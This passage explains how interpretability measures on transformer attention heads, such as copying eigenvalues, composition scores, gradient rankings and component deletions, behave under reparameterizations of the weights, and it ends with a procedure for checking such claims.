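Elhage and colleagues looked for copying heads in the token-to-token matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. The matrix is far too large to decompose directly, but $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a $64 \times 64$ matrix is enough:

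$$K = W_V W_E W_U W_O .$$

Changing the split turns $K$ into $G K G^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Changing the units of the residual stream doesn't affect them either, because the resulting changes to $W_V$ and $W_E$ cancel, as do those to $W_U$ and $W_O$. The calculation doesn't use an SVD, so the eigenvalues are unchanged under all four freedoms, provided that the weights include the normalization gains.

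The eigenvalues of $M$ alone are less robust, because folding changes only the side that reads. The toy head has eigenvalues of about 8.7 and −5.7. After its first column doubles to absorb a gain, they are about 15.5 and −6.5. One way to summarize such a list is the copying score

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} ,$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and typically near 0 for a random matrix. For the toy head it rises from 0.21 to 0.41 when the gain moves.

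An invariant can still fail to measure what its name suggests. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a head that multiplies token vectors by

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet when the head attends to the first token, it lowers that token's score by 1. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and considered other tests, including how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. They also saw heads in larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of individual tokens, which none of these tests fully captures. They still treated the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

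### Composition scores

A composition score measures how much a later head reads from what an earlier head wrote. If $A$ is the earlier head's OV matrix and $B$ the later head's QK or OV matrix, Elhage and colleagues use

$$C = \frac{\|BA\|_F}{\|B\|_F\, \|A\|_F} ,$$

and subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. The blog post *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* writes the numerator in terms of the two SVDs:

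$$\|BA\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \left(\sigma_i^B \sigma_j^A\right)^2 \left(v_i^B \cdot u_j^A\right)^2 .$$

Squaring the dot products removes the sign ambiguity. Within a tied group, the singular values are equal and the squared dot products add up to the same total in every basis. The post initially defined composition as strong when two heads share the same singular vectors, but dropped this definition because tied singular values allow infinitely many bases. It argues that any good measure should give the same answer for all of them.

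The score depends on the gain that acts between the two heads. The stored weights leave out this gain, so the product $BA$ is missing a factor. Folding the gain into the weights corrects the product, but the norms in the denominator still depend on the stream's units.

The score also depends on the shape of the spectrum. If two heads each have 64 equal nonzero singular values, and the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier one writes to, their score is only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, compared with about 0.03 for random subspaces of a 1024-dimensional stream. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator, $\sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_i^B \sigma_i^A)^2}$, which raises the score of this perfect match to 1. The new score reaches 1 when the two heads' directions match and have the same order of strength.

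A bug in the original work shows how easily an invariance can go astray. To save time, Elhage and colleagues' software reordered the factors of $BA$, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the norm. In one of the two reordered forms, it computed

$$\| W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)T} \|_F ,$$

where the numbers mark the earlier and later heads. A change of basis inside the later head turns the matrix between the bars into $G(\cdot)G^{-1}$, which can change its norm by any factor. For example, with $G = \operatorname{diag}(10, 1)$, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner gets a 10 there instead. The mistaken score therefore depended on the arbitrary split of the weights, while the intended one did not. The corrected diagram kept the main finding, that induction heads rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. It also revealed connections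 that the first diagram had missed.

### Projectors

A projector describes a subspace without choosing a basis. For a group of write directions it is $U_g U_g^T$. For a head's entire read subspace, the value matrix is enough:

$$P_V = W_V^T (W_V W_V^T)^{-1} W_V .$$

Replacing $W_V$ by $G W_V$ leaves $P_V$ unchanged because the factors of $G$ cancel. To compare two heads, one can compute $\operatorname{tr}(P_1 P_2)$, the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between their subspaces. For two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 1024-dimensional stream, this sum ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces give about 4.

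Projectors ignore singular values, so a direction that the head reads with a singular value of 0.6 counts as much as one with a singular value of 10. Composition scores weight directions by their singular values, so two heads that share only weak directions can have a large subspace overlap but a low composition score.

### An invariant for rotary heads

Bento measures how much a rotary head's QK matrix $W_Q^T R_n W_K$ changes with the distance $n$ between tokens:

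$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\| W_Q^T (R_n - I) W_K \|_F^2}{\| W_Q^T W_K \|_F^2} , \qquad \mathcal{D} = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\} ,$$

with distances up to the model's context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on position at any of these distances, whatever the input.

If a head used only one frequency plane, with equal strength in both directions, each term would be $2 - 2\cos(n\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the angle the plane rotates per position. A slowly rotating plane gives terms near 0 at most distances, and a fast one gives terms that average about 2. A low $\rho$ therefore suggests that the head matches tokens mainly through slowly rotating planes.

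The number $\rho$ doesn't change under any of the query-key reparameterizations that rotary encoding allows, and it involves no singular vectors. But it depends on the residual stream's units, so folding the normalization gain into the weights would generally change it. Bento also notes that adding the same amount to all of a destination token's scores leaves attention unchanged but can change $\rho$. He expects weight decay to keep this effect small.

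Bento compared $\rho$ with an induction score in four models, measuring the score on repeated random sequences. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
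| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

This is good evidence that an invariant of the weights can carry information about behaviour. The invariant is less useful for picking out individual heads, since the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 300 candidates. Bento says that $\rho$ measures whether a head can use position, not whether it does so on a given input, and regards a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. The correlations are consistent with this but don't prove that a low $\rho$ is necessary.

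He also used $\rho$ to choose which heads to change with YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary encoding for longer texts. On short texts, applying YaRN to all of Mistral's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. The comparison has no random half of the heads as a control, and changing fewer heads would probably do less damage whichever ones they were.

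### Gradient scores

Researchers also rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then prune the heads with the smallest gradients. This ranking fails under reparameterization. Multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ shrinks the query gradient by a factor of $c$ and enlarges the key gradient by the same factor. With original squared gradient norms $a$ for the keys and $b$ for the queries, the combined score is

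$$S(c) = \sqrt{a c^2 + b / c^2} .$$

Suppose one head has $a = b = 1$ and another has $a = b = 4$. Their scores are 1.4 and 2.8. Rescaling the first head with $c = 3$ raises its score to 3.0, which reverses the ranking although neither head's function has changed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that rescaling can produce any ranking if the gradients are nonzero.

The paper tested this in 66 audits of attention layers in text classifiers. Rescaling typically left only one of the three top-ranked heads in the top three, while the models' predictions stayed the same. The effect was largest when the author pruned 22 heads from an ELECTRA model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The two rankings disagreed on four of the heads. Accuracy after pruning was 50.92% with the ranking from the original weights and 94.84% with the ranking from the rescaled weights. Since the original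 split gave the worse result here, it should not be assumed to be the right one.

These rescalings were deliberate, and ordinary checkpoints are closer to balance. In eight public models, balancing the paired weights required rescaling them by factors between 0.84 and 1.08. But even mild rescalings of a DistilBERT classifier reduced the average overlap of the top three heads to 0.79.

Several remedies gave identical top-three lists in all 66 audits. One balances the paired weights before computing gradients. Another multiplies each gradient norm by the norm of the matching weights, which cancels $c$. A third measures the effect of removing the head. But two splits can give the same bad ranking, and according to the paper, pruning with balanced gradients can still harm accuracy.

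### Deleting one component of a tied pair

The effect of deleting one member of a tied pair depends on the basis, even though deletion seems safer than a gradient because it changes the model's behaviour directly. If two components both have singular value 10 and the input is $v_1$, their combined output is $10 u_1$. Deleting component 1 reduces that output to zero, which suggests that component 1 was entirely responsible.

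Now rotate the pair by 45° first, which leaves the OV matrix unchanged:

$$v_1' = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad v_2' = \frac{v_2 - v_1}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_1' = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad u_2' = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt 2} .$$

Deleting the new component 1 leaves only component 2, whose output for the same input is

$$10\,(v_2' \cdot v_1)\, u_2' = 5 u_1 - 5 u_2 .$$

This vector has length 7.07, so 71% of the output remains. Its direction has also changed, because the edit leaves half of the original component along $u_1$ and adds an equal component along $-u_2$ that the intact head does not produce for this input. After a rotation by an angle $\varphi$, the remaining length is $10 \sin\varphi$, so the same experiment can leave anywhere from 0% to 100% of the output.

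Nearly equal singular values cause the same problem, even if no one chooses a rotation. In the earlier example, with singular values of 10.005 and 9.995, a perturbation of 0.05 turns the singular vectors by 42°. Deleting the leading component then leaves 67% of the response to the old $v_1$, whereas it left none before the perturbation.

Deleting both components makes the output zero for every input in the plane, whichever basis is used. The effect of deleting only one depends on the basis, but averaging over inputs can hide this. If the inputs are spread evenly over the plane, removing either component halves the average squared output in every basis.

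Deleting a coordinate of the value vector is riskier still. Let a two-dimensional head have $M = I$, and split it with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = G, \quad W_O = G^{-1} .$$

The first coordinate contributes a matrix with the top row $(1, 10)$ and zeros below. Deleting this coordinate changes the OV matrix by about 10, although both of the head's singular values are 1. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that for any matrix of rank $r$, deleting one coordinate can change the product by any amount from $\sigma_r$ upwards, depending on how the matrix is factored. The change can't be smaller, because the edited matrix has lower rank, and every matrix of lower rank is at least $\sigma_r$ away from the original.

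### Three sample claims

"This head has a direction for writing" can be a claim about a subspace or about a component. The subspace claim is unaffected by sign flips, rotations and changes of factorization. One way to test it starts with a list of words about writing, chosen in advance. The test averages their rows of the unembedding, subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary, and scales the result to a unit vector $w$. The length of $U^T w$, where the columns of $U$ are the head's write directions, measures how much of $w$ lies in the write subspace. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 1024-dimensional stream would give about 0.25. Other heads in the same layer are a better baseline, since trained heads are not random with respect to the vocabulary.

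To test whether the head also uses this direction, one can remove $w$ from its output by replacing $M$ with $(I - w w^T) M$, which needs no SVD. If the head does use $w$, this edit should lower the scores of writing words in suitable contexts more than removing other directions of similar strength does. The narrower claim that component 2 is the writing direction also requires a wide gap on both sides of its singular value and a clearer theme than rotated directions from the same subspace have.

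"This direction means fire rather than ice" fails as it stands, because the opposite vector is equally valid. The claim has to include the input. For an input $x$, component $k$ changes the score of "fire" relative to "ice" in proportion to

$$\sigma_k\, (v_k^T x)\; u_k^T (t_{\text{fire}} - t_{\text{ice}}) ,$$

and a joint flip leaves this number unchanged. The defensible version is therefore something like "when the source token is about heat, this component favours fire over ice". To support it, one would show the number for many real inputs, including inputs that favour ice. If the component belongs to a near-tied group, the sum of this expression over the group is the stable quantity, and the claim should be about the group.

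The claim that most top singular vectors are interpretable is about a percentage, which could stay the same even if every individual vector changed. The claim has not yet been tested in a blind comparison with rotated directions from the same trained subspace, and the 2022 random-matrix control can't replace that test.

Such a test needs a fair number of vectors. If 38 of 50 singular vectors had a theme and 30 of 50 rotated ones did, the difference of 16 percentage points would be only about 1.7 standard errors. With 200 of each and the same proportions, it would be about 3.5. (Vectors from the same matrix are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

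*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* makes a similar claim about MLP matrices, where the effect of reparameterization depends on the activation function. In GPT-2, reordering the neurons does not change the residual-stream singular vectors. But with functions such as ReLU, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* explains, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the MLP's output. Llama-style MLPs allow the same rescaling between their up- and down-projections. Rescaling only some neurons changes the singular vectors of each matrix, so for these models the claim also needs a stated rule for balancing each neuron's input and output weights.

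### A checking procedure

1. **State the preprocessing.** Report the choices about gain, centring and whitening, and make the same ones for every head under comparison.

2. **Decompose the product.** There is no need to build the full $1024 \times 1024$ matrix. Write $W_O = Q_1 R_1$ and $W_V^T = Q_2 R_2$, where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal. The SVD of the $64 \times 64$ matrix $R_1 R_2^T = A \Sigma B^T$ then gives $U = Q_1 A$ and $V = Q_2 B$, with no spurious components after the 64th. As a check on the code, apply a random invertible $G$ to the stored factors, confirm that the model's outputs are the same, and repeat the analysis. Any conclusion that changes by more than sign flips, rotations within ties or rounding error depends on the split.

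3. **Report gaps.** List the singular values, or at least the distance from each one in the claim to its neighbours. By the two-component formula, keeping the turn below 5° requires a gap of more than about 11 times the coupling.

4. **Perturb and recompute.** Choose a perturbation that matters for the claim, such as rounding to the format in which people will run the model or the change between neighbouring checkpoints. Match the old and new vectors by the absolute value of their dot product.

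5. **Compare subspaces.** If a vector has moved, compute the principal angles for its near-tied group. A dot product of 0.92 with principal angles near zero means that the vector has turned by about 23° inside a stable subspace. If the angles are large too, the group is too small or the perturbation has changed the head substantially.

6. **Test rotated bases.** Rotate the read and write directions of the group together, say 99 times at random, and recompute whatever supports the claim: theme ratings, sparsity or the effect of a deletion. Include the off-diagonal terms when the singular values are not exactly equal. If the singular basis were no different from the others, it would beat all 99 only about once in 100 tries. If it doesn't stand out, the claim should name the subspace and not the vector.
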